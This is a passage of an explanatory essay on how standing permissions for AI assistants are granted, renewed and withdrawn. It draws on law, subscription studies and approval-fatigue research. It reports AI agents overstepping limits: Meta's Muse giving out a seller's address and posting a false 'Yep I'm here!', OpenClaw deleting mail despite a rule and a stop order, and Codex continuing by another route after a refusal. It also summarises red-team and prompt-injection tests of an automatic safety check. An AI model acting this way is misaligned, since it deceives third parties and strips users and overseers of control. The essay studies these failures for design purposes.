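Discretionary investment accounts combine written authority with later checks. The broker can buy and sell for a customer without asking about each trade. Rule 3260 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, requires the customer to authorise a named individual in writing beforehand and the firm to accept the account in writing. A supervisor must then promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and frequently review the account for trades that are too large or too numerous.

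FINRA has a looser rule for small decisions. A customer who orders 100 shares of a particular company can let the broker choose the time and price without written authority. The customer has already chosen what to buy and how much, so the broker has little left to decide. The broker's discretion normally expires at the end of the same business day.

### Payments that vary

People often have to agree to recurring payments before they know the amount. A customer who lets an electricity company charge her account has clearly authorised a January payment of the usual size, but perhaps not one five times as large.

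The EU's second Payment Services Directive addresses this question after the payment has been made. A payer can get a refund of a payment she authorised if her authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the amount exceeded what she could reasonably have expected, given her past spending, her contract and the circumstances. She has eight weeks to ask, and for ordinary euro direct debits she doesn't need to give a reason. These refunds cover payments initiated by or through the recipient, such as direct debits and card charges, but not a bank transfer that Priya's assistant sends.

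American law relies on advance notice. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, a customer must authorise recurring withdrawals in writing or an electronic equivalent. If a withdrawal will differ from the last one or from the agreed amount, the company or the bank must send her notice of the amount and date at least ten days ahead. They may also offer to notify her only when the amount falls outside a range she has accepted. If Priya's insurer charged $310 last year and she accepts anything up to $350, a $340 renewal can go through without notice, but a $400 renewal would require it.

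This is a good model for an assistant. Priya decides on the range once, and afterwards she hears only about unusual cases. But it works because the payee, purpose and interval stay the same and only the amount changes.

Engineers have built similar limits into payments by AI agents. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In that version, a user who won't be present for a purchase cryptographically signs an "intent mandate" beforehand, which states what the agent may buy and sets conditions such as a maximum price and a time limit. If she is present, she approves a "cart mandate" that lists the exact items and price. The shop and the payment company can check that a purchase matches what she signed, which avoids many arguments about apparent authority.

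A signed mandate proves what limits the user set, but a purchase can meet all of them and still be wrong. For example, Priya might sign a mandate for home insurance up to $400, and her assistant might find a $340 policy that excludes flooding. The price is within the limit, but Priya lives beside a river, which the assistant should know from her address.

Outsiders may also refuse to deal with an assistant, even if its user has authorized it. Vogel reports that banks found personal AI agents operating inside customers' online accounts in October 2026, and that the head of JPMorgan Chase said the bank would not let in unvetted ones. The White House adviser David Sacks replied that the customers had shared their data willingly. That is true, but a customer's permission covers only what the agent may do on her behalf and doesn't oblige her bank to let the agent in.

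### A test in five steps

These rules can be combined into a test for whether a general permission covers a particular act:

1. Is the act of a kind that the permission names?
2. If not, is it incidental to an act of that kind, as buying gasoline is to delivering a package?
3. Would the user be surprised, given what she has said, what she has approved before and what has changed since?
4. Does the act belong to a class that needs express words?
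5. Does it bind or expose somebody else?

If the answers to steps 1 and 2 are both no, the act is outside the permission and the assistant must ask. If the act passes either step, the other three can still stop it. If the act would probably surprise the user, that is a reason to ask, because it suggests that the assistant has misread her. An act in the express-words class needs a permission that mentions it, even if the assistant is sure she would agree.

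The law has no ready-made list for step 4. For a personal assistant, a sensible list would include spending money beyond an agreed range, giving away her property, ending a contract or giving up a right, speaking for her in her personal relationships, and reading or disclosing sensitive information. It would leave out ordinary editing of files and records, which OpenAI's list of actions that may need additional review includes. The list also has to be short enough for users to go through once, because they would tick every item on a list of forty without reading it.

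A general permission can cover acts that affect other people, since nearly every email affects its recipient. But the assistant needs better evidence of what the user wants in these cases, because the other person had no say in the settings and may be harmed by a mistake. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) likewise recommends concentrating human attention on acts that are consequential or hard to reverse, cases of high uncertainty, and acts that affect people other than the user.

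Priya's choice of "Allow low-risk actions" is hard to apply at step 1 because it doesn't specify a kind of act. At most, it covers small, private changes that she can easily undo.

| Act | Named or incidental? | Surprising? | Needs express words? | Affects others? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a reminder | Yes | No | No | No | Go ahead |
| Draft a reply to the plumber | Yes | No | No | Not until she sends it | Go ahead |
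| Accept the dinner invitation | No | Quite possibly | Yes, it speaks for her to a friend | Yes, her host | Ask |
| Renew the insurance for $340 | No | Depends on last year's price and terms | Yes, it spends her money | Hardly | Ask |
| Cancel the $12 subscription | No | Yes, if she loses an old price or her photographs | Yes, it ends a contract | Yes, if her family shares it | Ask |
| Read her bank transactions | The menu allows reading | Probably | Yes, they can reveal her health and religion | Yes, people she pays or lends to | Ask once |

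Better wording would change most of these results. Suppose Priya writes, "Renew my home insurance each year if the cover is the same and the price is under $350." She has now named the kind of act and expressly authorized the spending. If the cover is the same and the price is $340, the assistant should renew the policy and tell her afterwards. If she writes, "Accept invitations from my parents when I'm free," the assistant could accept an invitation from her parents but not one from her friend.

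The bank transactions show why step 4 has to be separate from step 2. If Priya writes, "Cancel any subscription I haven't used for six months", reading her transactions is incidental to that, much as buying gasoline is incidental to the delivery. An assistant that stopped at step 2 would therefore read them without mentioning it. The power of attorney rules treat gifts the same way. An agent can't infer the power to make gifts from a general grant, however helpful a gift might be.

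Surprise is the weakest part of the test. A good secretary knows after a year what would surprise her employer, but an assistant may have to predict Priya's reaction to a kind of act it has never done for her and she may never have thought about. When it can't tell, it should treat its uncertainty as a reason to ask, at least if the act passes steps 1 and 2 only on a generous reading.

### The keyboard sale

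A sale in September 2026 shows how hard these questions are to answer when the permission comes from a settings screen. Matt Robb, a Toronto YouTuber, let Meta's Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day as an experiment. According to *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026), Muse agreed to what he called a "lowball price" for a computer keyboard, gave a buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup.

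The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. and messaged several times. At 9:27 Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse apologized to the buyer in Robb's name, and told Robb about all this late that night. Robb told it never to agree to another pickup without checking with him first.

David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, said he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that when Meta had looked into similar reports, it had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb replied that Muse did not ask him about the sale until the buyer was already there. In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) pointed out at the time that Singleton's statement described other cases and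 that Robb's screenshots didn't prove Muse had exceeded its permissions.

Three weeks later, an Associated Press story published by KSL, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, gave a fuller explanation. Robb had learned from Meta that Muse shared his address because of "always allow" permissions he granted when he first connected it to his Marketplace profile. He had also put his pickup address in a template for Muse to use when answering buyers. He had assumed it would still check with him before giving out the address or accepting an offer.

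The test gives a different answer for each thing that Muse did.

**Accepting an offer** is probably within the permission. An auctioneer may accept bids, and someone who hands over his listings for a day can expect the agent to agree to a reasonable price. Whether the keyboard's price was too low depends on what Robb had told Muse, and the reports don't mention a minimum for it. Robb had set a minimum for another item, and Muse suggested to a buyer that he would take $100 less than that. This exceeded the permission however it is read, and Meta acknowledged the error.

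An assistant needs explicit permission to tell a stranger where someone lives. Robb wrote his address into a template for replies to buyers, so Meta can fairly argue that he gave that permission. But a seller can reasonably expect his address to go only to a buyer with whom he has agreed on a time, and the template doesn't show that Robb had dropped that condition.

Somebody has to collect the keyboard, so arranging a pickup is incidental to selling it locally. But a pickup at Robb's home requires Robb to be there, and Muse could not know whether he would be without asking him. A human agent who sent a buyer to his client's door without telling the client would have failed at the task, even if nobody had told him to check.

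No permission that Robb gave could reasonably cover replying "Yep I'm here!", because that was a false statement about where he was. The buyer also lost more of his evening because of it.

So Singleton and Robb could both be right. Muse may have stayed within a setting that let it send messages without asking and still have done things Robb had never agreed to. The software can check whether a setting allows it to use the messaging tool, but deciding whether Robb would want this message to go to this buyer at 9:27 p.m. takes further judgment.

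The Associated Press story doesn't give the wording of the "always allow" screen, so it's unclear whether the screen mentioned offers and pickups or only access to Marketplace. Meta's explanation, as Robb relayed it, covers the address but not the decision to invite the buyer. Meta and Robb also did not publicly resolve whether Muse asked him anything before the buyer arrived. Even in Robb's account, Muse did ask eventually, but Shi and DiFranzo say that a check that follows a payment or a sent message "records consent too late", and the same is true of such a question.

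Shi and DiFranzo also found that outsiders can seldom learn where such checks occur. Of the 63 public papers and documents about AI agents they audited, 40 clearly showed how the agents used tools, but only 6 clearly showed where the checkpoints were, and one clearly described a way for people to challenge what an agent had done. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and they caution that companies may have controls they don't publish. But a user choosing "always allow" has only the published description to go on. Muse had been downloaded more than 10 million times by mid-November, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026).

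Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he said he might try it again. His instruction about pickups was a sensible standing rule and would have saved the buyer a wasted trip. It would not have prevented the $100 mistake, because Muse went below a minimum price Robb had already given it.

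## How should standing consent be renewed and withdrawn?

A permission like Robb's "always allow" can stop matching what a person wants without being revoked, often because the person has forgotten it. Priya chose "Allow low-risk actions" in March, and by December she may remember connecting her calendar but not her bank account.

Her circumstances can also change. For example, she might sell the car whose insurance the assistant renews every autumn. And the assistant can gain new abilities under an old setting. ChatGPT's "Always allow" covers supported future actions, so if a connected app later adds a way to share files or issue refunds, the old click may cover that too. The assistant would then have wider permission than Priya gave it, although she had done nothing. Jenkins and colleagues list open research questions about what evidence should justify recertifying an agent and how its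 overseers' duties change after an update or a connection to new tools.

### What subscribers do when they have to choose again

The best evidence on forgotten permissions comes from subscriptions, in which a customer lets a company charge her every month until she cancels. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used payment card replacements to see who leaves when staying takes a decision. When a bank replaces an expired or missing card, the subscriber usually has to enter the new details to keep the service, so doing nothing that month ends the subscription instead of continuing it.

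The economists followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large American services, all held by people who got a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up. A service lost about 2% of its original subscribers in an ordinary month, and about 8% a month around a card replacement. Purchases of gas and groceries on the same accounts recovered fully, which suggests that the losses weren't part of a general disruption to spending.

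To estimate how much sellers gain from inertia, Einav and colleagues modelled a subscriber whose interest in the service changes from month to month. Each month, with probability λ, she considers whether to keep subscribing. If she does, she cancels when the service is worth less to her than its price, and if she doesn't, she keeps paying. In the month after a card replacement, λ is 1. In other months, the best estimate of λ averages 0.18 across the ten services, so a typical subscriber makes a decision about once every five or six months. The interval ranges from two months to about 22, depending on the service.

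Compared with full attention, this raised sellers' revenue by 87% on average. The increase ranged from 14% for one service to 230% for another, whose subscribers stayed for an average of 14.2 months instead of the 3.9 expected with full attention. A second model, which assumes that people pay full attention but find cancelling a nuisance, fits the data nearly as well and gives an average increase of 120%. Strulov-Shlain points out in *Discussion* that the right remedy depends on why people don't cancel. A reminder helps people who have forgotten, but those who put off cancelling because they dread the phone call need a cancel button.

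Some people who let a subscription lapse when they got a new card probably still wanted it and hadn't got round to entering the new number. About 20% of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more came back within the study period.

Einav and colleagues only observed people who had already signed up. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, also counted people who didn't sign up. In 2018 they randomly assigned different trial offers to 1.4 million readers who reached a European newspaper's paywall. The trials lasted two or four weeks and cost nothing or €0.99. Unless the reader cancelled, some trials turned into a paid subscription that eventually cost €34.99 a month. The others ended automatically.

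Many readers avoided the offers that renewed. People who saw one were 35% less likely to take out any subscription during the trial period, and 23% less likely to subscribe at any point in the nearly two years the study tracked them. Fewer than three readers in a thousand subscribed during the trial period, so the result applies to the small group who might pay for news.

Readers had good reason to be wary of renewing offers, since those who accepted one and stayed on hardly used the website they were paying for. Miller and colleagues estimate that 35–55% of readers act promptly, while the rest have an 81–85% chance each month of failing to cancel a subscription they want to end. That is close to the 82% chance of inattention implied by the card study's average, although the two studies used quite different methods. Of these inert readers, 83–92% knew they tended not to cancel and took it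 into account.

A company that offers only permanent permissions may therefore deter its more careful users. Miller and colleagues suggest that firms that credibly promise easy cancellation and timely reminders could gain more customers and more revenue. Their experiment supports the claim about customers better than the claim about revenue. The renewing offers brought in about 2.5 cents more per reader throughout, but the difference was no longer statistically significant by month 16.

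Readers who wrongly expected to cancel on time were also up to five times as common among those who accepted a renewing offer as in the whole population. If assistants attract users in the same way, many people with permanent permissions will have been sure they would remember to switch them off. A forgotten subscription appears on a bank statement, but users will have nothing to remind them of a forgotten permission until the assistant does something unwelcome with it.

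British pension law makes refusals expire. About every three years, employers must re-enrol eligible staff who opted out of the workplace pension, and anyone who still doesn't want it has to opt out again. This is reasonable for a pension, since some staff will have meant to rejoin, and those who opt out promptly get their contributions back. An assistant company shouldn't do the same by switching message reading back on for users who turned it off, because once its software has read a month of Priya's messages, that can't be undone. Her refusal should last until she changes it, even if her consent is set to expire.

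### Ending consent in law

Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting. The European Data Protection Board gives the example of a music festival whose customers can consent online to marketing but have to phone a call centre during office hours to withdraw. The festival breaks the rule even though the call is free. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses of the data unlawful, but the company has to stop, and it must normally delete whatever it held only because the person had consented.

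The GDPR sets no expiry date for consent. The European Data Protection Board recommends refreshing consent at appropriate intervals, and says the original consent is no longer valid if the use of data changes considerably. If a company relies on consent, giving its assistant a new ability can therefore invalidate the consent a user gave earlier.

A user can give ChatGPT a permanent permission with one tap on an approval card. To withdraw it for one account, OpenAI's instructions have the user open Settings, go to Apps or Plugins, select the plugin, open the account's settings from the menu beside it, choose another option, and save. These steps are easy, but they take more effort than one tap. A company that needed to satisfy Article 7(3) would do better to put a "stop allowing this" button on every notice that the assistant had acted under the permission.

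In the United States, the main dispute about ending consent concerns payments. In October 2024 the FTC adopted a "click to cancel" rule for offers in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay. According to the FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026), the rule would have banned misleading claims and required sellers to disclose important terms before taking billing details, get clear consent to the renewal itself, and offer a simple way to stop all recurring charges immediately.

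A federal appeals court struck down the rule on 8 July 2025, shortly before businesses had to comply with all of it. The court ruled this way because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law requires for rules with large economic effects, not because it objected to easy cancellation. In February 2026 the FTC restored the older text, which dates from 1973 and covers only arrangements like product-of-the-month clubs. FTC staff had estimated that only 25 sellers were subject to it.

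The FTC then started again with its *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), which invited comments until 13 April on whether to write a new rule. The law firm Covington (2026) noted that the agency could then propose one or take no further action. In May, another firm, Jones Day (2026), still described the 2024 rule as not in effect. New York City's own version, which took effect on 1 October, requires subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start, according to Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett's *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (2026).

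Federal law already requires online sellers to get express informed consent before charging for a subscription and to provide simple ways to stop the charges, under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. The FTC used the act against Amazon, alleging that the company led people into joining Prime without their knowledge and made leaving complicated in order to keep them. Amazon denied wrongdoing but settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion for customers. *How to File a Claim in the $2.5 Billion Amazon Prime Settlement* (Greene, 2026) reports an estimate of 35 million people affected.

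According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the settlement requires a clear button for declining Prime and a cancellation process similar to the sign-up process. Some customers had to file a claim by July 2026 to get their money, which is a lot to expect of people who hadn't got round to cancelling. Lake reports in *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers* that a revised order has since made all remaining payments automatic and raised the maximum refund from $51 to $200. The FTC (2026) announced the additional payments in September.

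The 2010 Act applies to recurring charges. It would help Priya stop paying for an assistant, but it doesn't entitle her to an easy way to stop the assistant from reading her mail.

### What a withdrawal has to reach

When Priya connects her mailbox, her email provider normally gives the assistant an access token rather than her password. The token is a string of characters that the assistant's software sends with each request. It often works for only about an hour, so the software uses a longer-lived refresh token to get new access tokens. How much Priya stops by withdrawing consent depends on where she withdraws it.

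| What Priya does | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the setting to "Always ask" | Reading and acting without her approval | The tokens still work, so the limit depends on the assistant's software |
| Disconnects the account in the assistant | New requests to her mailbox | Use of what the assistant has already copied or remembered |
| Revokes access in her email account | Any new token, whatever the assistant's software does | An access token already issued may work until it expires |
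| Deletes the assistant's memory and stored data | Later use of what it learned | Use of copies that other people or companies received |

Users can easily miss the last step. OpenAI keeps app permissions separate from its controls for memory, data retention and model training, so disconnecting a mailbox doesn't necessarily remove what ChatGPT remembers from it. OpenAI also warns that, in workplaces, controls on direct actions in an app don't necessarily restrict information from data ChatGPT has already synced.

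Withdrawal is harder to carry out when a task is half finished. Suppose Priya says stop while the assistant is moving her home insurance to a cheaper company. If it has cancelled the old policy but not yet bought the new one, stopping at once leaves her house uninsured. The assistant should still stop, but it should immediately tell her what is unfinished and let her choose what to do next. It can avoid this problem by buying the new policy before cancelling the old one, so that her house stays insured if it stops between the two steps. It also has to check before every step that it still has permission, because a check made only at the start can't detect a later withdrawal.

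An assistant may pass parts of a job to sub-agents, which are separate AI processes. A sub-agent with its own token and its own copy of the instructions may carry on after the main assistant has stopped. One remedy is to give each sub-agent only a short-lived permission that depends on the main one, so that ending the main permission also ends the sub-agent's. This is harder across companies. Jenkins and colleagues observe that a supervisor may see only the final output, while somebody else controls the logs of the steps in between.

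Nobody can take back information that the assistant has already given to a person, for example by telling the plumber that Priya will be away on Tuesday. The GDPR requires a company that deletes someone's data to tell the other recipients, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. But a recipient that has its own legal ground for keeping the data may keep it.

### The OpenClaw inbox

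An incident in February 2026 shows what can happen when a limit and an order to stop both depend on the agent following them. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had been using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on a test inbox, where it had behaved well for weeks. On 23 February she pointed it at her real email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts the incident from her posts on X.

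The real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room. This apparently removed Yue's rule about waiting for approval, and the agent started deleting messages. She told it to stop, but it kept going. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini, the desktop computer that hosted it.

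Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, and it replied that it did and had violated it. That reply is only weak evidence against the explanation that the rule had been lost, because a model's account of its own earlier behavior can be wrong and her question had just reminded the agent of the rule. Whether or not the rule had been lost, Yue had never permitted the deletions.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but the software deserves more of the blame than that suggests. It had behaved well for weeks on a small inbox, which gave her a reason to trust it but couldn't show what would happen when the text no longer fitted in its context window. Her instruction was clear, so better wording probably wouldn't have helped.

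A limit outside the model would have stopped the deletions, whatever the model remembered. For example, if OpenClaw's token had allowed it only to read mail, the email provider would have refused every deletion. A stop control that ended the process or cancelled its tokens would also have worked without the agent's cooperation, and Yue could have used one from her phone. People need to be able to withdraw permission without the agent's cooperation because they are most likely to want to withdraw it when the agent has stopped following instructions.

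### Four ways to renew a permission

A user can only withdraw a permission she remembers. Designers can make up for forgetting in several ways, each with its own drawback for the user.

| Design | Burden | What it protects against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry, such as every year | One question per permission, whether or not anything has changed | Forgotten permissions | Changes soon after a renewal |
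| Expiry after disuse | Almost none | Old permissions for things she has stopped doing | Permissions the assistant keeps using without her noticing |
| Renewal when abilities change | Depends on how often the company adds features | A setting that grows without her agreement | Changes in her own life |
| Periodic summary | A minute or two of reading | Unwelcome acts and misreadings she can still correct | Everything, if she doesn't read it |

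The subscription studies give some idea of what fixed expiry can do. Einav and colleagues found in both of their models that making subscribers choose again every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue sellers earn from inertia. They thought asking every month might be too much, since automatic renewal is convenient for people who want it.

This help may be more useful for permissions given to an assistant than for subscriptions. If Priya reviewed her permissions as rarely as subscribers reviewed the least watched service, one she no longer wanted would last about 22 months on average. With yearly expiry, it would last at most 12 months, and about 6 on average if her wishes changed at a random point in the year. Shorter periods protect her better, but people tire of repeated requests and start to approve them without reading. The EU used to require people who let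 a budgeting app read their bank account to confirm their identity with the bank every 90 days. In 2023 it extended this to 180 days, partly because the frequent checks were putting customers off.

Android already removes permissions from apps that their owner hasn't opened for a few months. Einav and colleagues suggest something similar for digital subscriptions, with active renewal required only for dormant accounts. A proactive assistant needs a different measure of disuse, because it may read Priya's bank transactions every night even if she hasn't looked at a result since spring. The expiry period should therefore start from the last time she used or responded to something the permission produced.

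Asking for consent again whenever the assistant's abilities change would be tiresome if every software update counted as a change. It would be enough to set each new kind of act to "ask" at first and leave the existing permission unchanged. Priya would then hear about a new ability only when the assistant first had a reason to use it. A summary is appealing because it needs no answer, but if the user hasn't read it, their silence can't count as renewal.

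Expiry also does less harm if the assistant asks again after a permission lapses instead of treating the action as forbidden. It can ask Priya the next time it has a task the permission would have covered, so she can decide about an actual case.

Suppose that in March she writes, "Read my bank transactions to find subscriptions I no longer use, and ask before you cancel any." Every three months, the assistant sends her a short summary of what it read, what it found and what she decided. In September the company gives the assistant the ability to dispute charges with her bank. Her permission doesn't cover disputes, so when the assistant finds a double charge in October, it asks whether she wants to dispute that charge.

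The following March the permission runs out, and the assistant asks whether to keep looking for unused subscriptions for another year, reminding her that it found four and she cancelled three. Apart from the questions about cancelling, the assistant has sent her six messages in a year (four summaries, one question about the dispute and one about renewal), as many as she would get in a day if it asked about everything.

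If she doesn't answer, the assistant stops reading her transactions, and she may pay for an unused subscription a little longer. If she says no, it should also stop any search in progress, disconnect the account unless she uses it for something else, and offer to delete the transactions it has stored and anything it remembers from them. The three subscriptions already cancelled stay cancelled.

Priya's permission to renew her home insurance needs different timing, because she could end up uninsured if the permission lapsed just before the policy ended. The assistant should ask about next year when it reports this year's renewal, in a message such as "I renewed your policy for $340. Should I do the same next year if the cover is unchanged and the price is under $350?" Priya can then see the current price when she decides, and she has eleven months to reply.

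## Do approval prompts, users' own rules or automatic review catch more unwanted actions?

The messages that renew Priya's permissions work only if she reads them, and research on older technology gives little reason to expect that she will. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few smartphone users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. In 2010, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell found that people almost automatically accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes both findings and adds a problem that is new with AI agents, which is that the facts a person needs to judge an action may have appeared several steps earlier.

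Users pay less attention to approval prompts as the number of prompts grows, which is called approval fatigue. An assistant can show fewer prompts by following rules its user wrote earlier, or by having a second AI model review actions in the user's place. In 2026 researchers and companies began to measure how well these methods work, mostly in programming.

### How often people refuse

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the company's figure was 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because someone who read every prompt would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all the requested actions were harmless, and Anthropic accepts that most probably are.

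The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. This difference doesn't measure attention alone, since users may reject a plan only to change one step. But a plan is also easier to judge. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) observe in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that most approval prompts in real products show a bare command on a single line, which tells the user less than any other common format.

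Many users respond by getting rid of the prompts. In June, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% who allow everything written in a language such as Python, which in practice is almost the same. These appear to be shares of all active users. If so, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows almost anything. Approval fatigue seems to be a major source of standing consent, because people give broad permissions to stop the questions, whether or not they have thought about what those permissions cover.

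*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on a mode that approves everything. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information to help. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. Incident reports don't count the people who approve everything and come to no harm, so these figures show how failures happen but don't measure how common they are.

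Programmers differ in how carefully they say they review permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the agent was no longer faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is a sensible way to focus their attention if they can recognise the dangerous requests.

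Similar evidence comes from people who review code written by AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) finds that reviewers' approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of their experience. The rise followed each reviewer's experience rather than the calendar, and the agents' proposals didn't get smaller. Reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, because approvals of code written by people fell over the same period. Still, reviewers may approve more because they have learned which jobs to give an agent. About a third of the 343 reviewers the study modelled individually showed no such rise.

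### One dangerous command

Approval rates don't show whether users have stopped reading the prompts or have nothing to object to. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

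Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a tester had checked everything that auto mode let through, the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so a human second check adds very little at that level of attention.

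Testers also blocked dangerous commands less often later in the session, stopping about 17% of those that came early but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Still, the drop is large and fits approval fatigue.

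There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% applies to people in general. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. They knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual, but they didn't know what the study measured. The danger was also one that software recognises well, because a command that destroys files looks much the same in any project, whereas only Priya knows whether she wants to have dinner with a particular friend.

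Anthropic's second comparison used sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a score of 7 or more out of 10, where 7 is something like deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, and a gap remained at every level of severity.

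This result answers the complaint about artificial settings but has other limitations. Flagged sessions aren't a random sample, so 6.3% is not the rate at which manual approval goes wrong. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. If the safety system flagged some sessions because of an action that auto mode then blocked, those sessions would count as harmless and lower auto mode's rate. The result makes it hard to argue that clicking through prompts is safer than auto mode, but it doesn't establish that auto mode more than halves the harm.

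Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the check in response, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or a file. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode, but the check had almost nothing left to catch, because Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks without it. Automatic review made a clearer difference in the same tests of OpenAI's Codex, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and about 6% with automatic review. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

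### Where automatic review goes wrong

In March, Anthropic published tests of the automatic check. Its staff had collected 52 real cases in which Claude was overeager, meaning that it tried to help but went further than the user had authorised. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees.

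In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a forced overwrite of the project's history. In legal terms, the overwrite was neither named in the request nor incidental to it. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier, and the check treated that one approval as covering later actions too. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

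The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the check to approve an action. This is a sensible precaution, but it also leaves the check with less information about why an action seemed necessary. Anthropic calls the 17% an improvement for anyone who had turned the checks off and "arguably a regression" for anyone who really reads every prompt. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

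A refusal can be as ambiguous as a permission. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude is instructed to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. Salerno and colleagues conclude that users need a way to say whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. If Priya refuses to let her assistant read her bank transactions, she may still be happy for it to search her email for receipts, or she may want it to stay out of her spending altogether.

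### Prompts that show the consequence

Hossain and colleagues tested whether bad prompts lead people to approve unsafe actions. They had 80 volunteers each approve or deny 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so nothing in the request shows the problem, which is where the file came from.

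Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| That, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

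Better information clearly helped, and most of the improvement came from adding facts. The evidence that organising those facts helped further is weak, because the adjusted difference between the last two prompts was 7.9 points, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Both prompts did equally badly when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, each with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

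Even with the plainest prompt, these volunteers stopped 45% of the unsafe actions, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The studies differ in many ways, but it probably matters a lot that Hossain and colleagues made half of the requests unsafe, which gave the volunteers a reason to keep looking. Real users may see hundreds of harmless requests for each unsafe one. The better prompts also took twice as long to answer as the plain one. At 33 seconds each, they would take a programmer with a hundred prompts a day 55 minutes, and Priya, with six, a little over three minutes.

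### Rules that users write themselves

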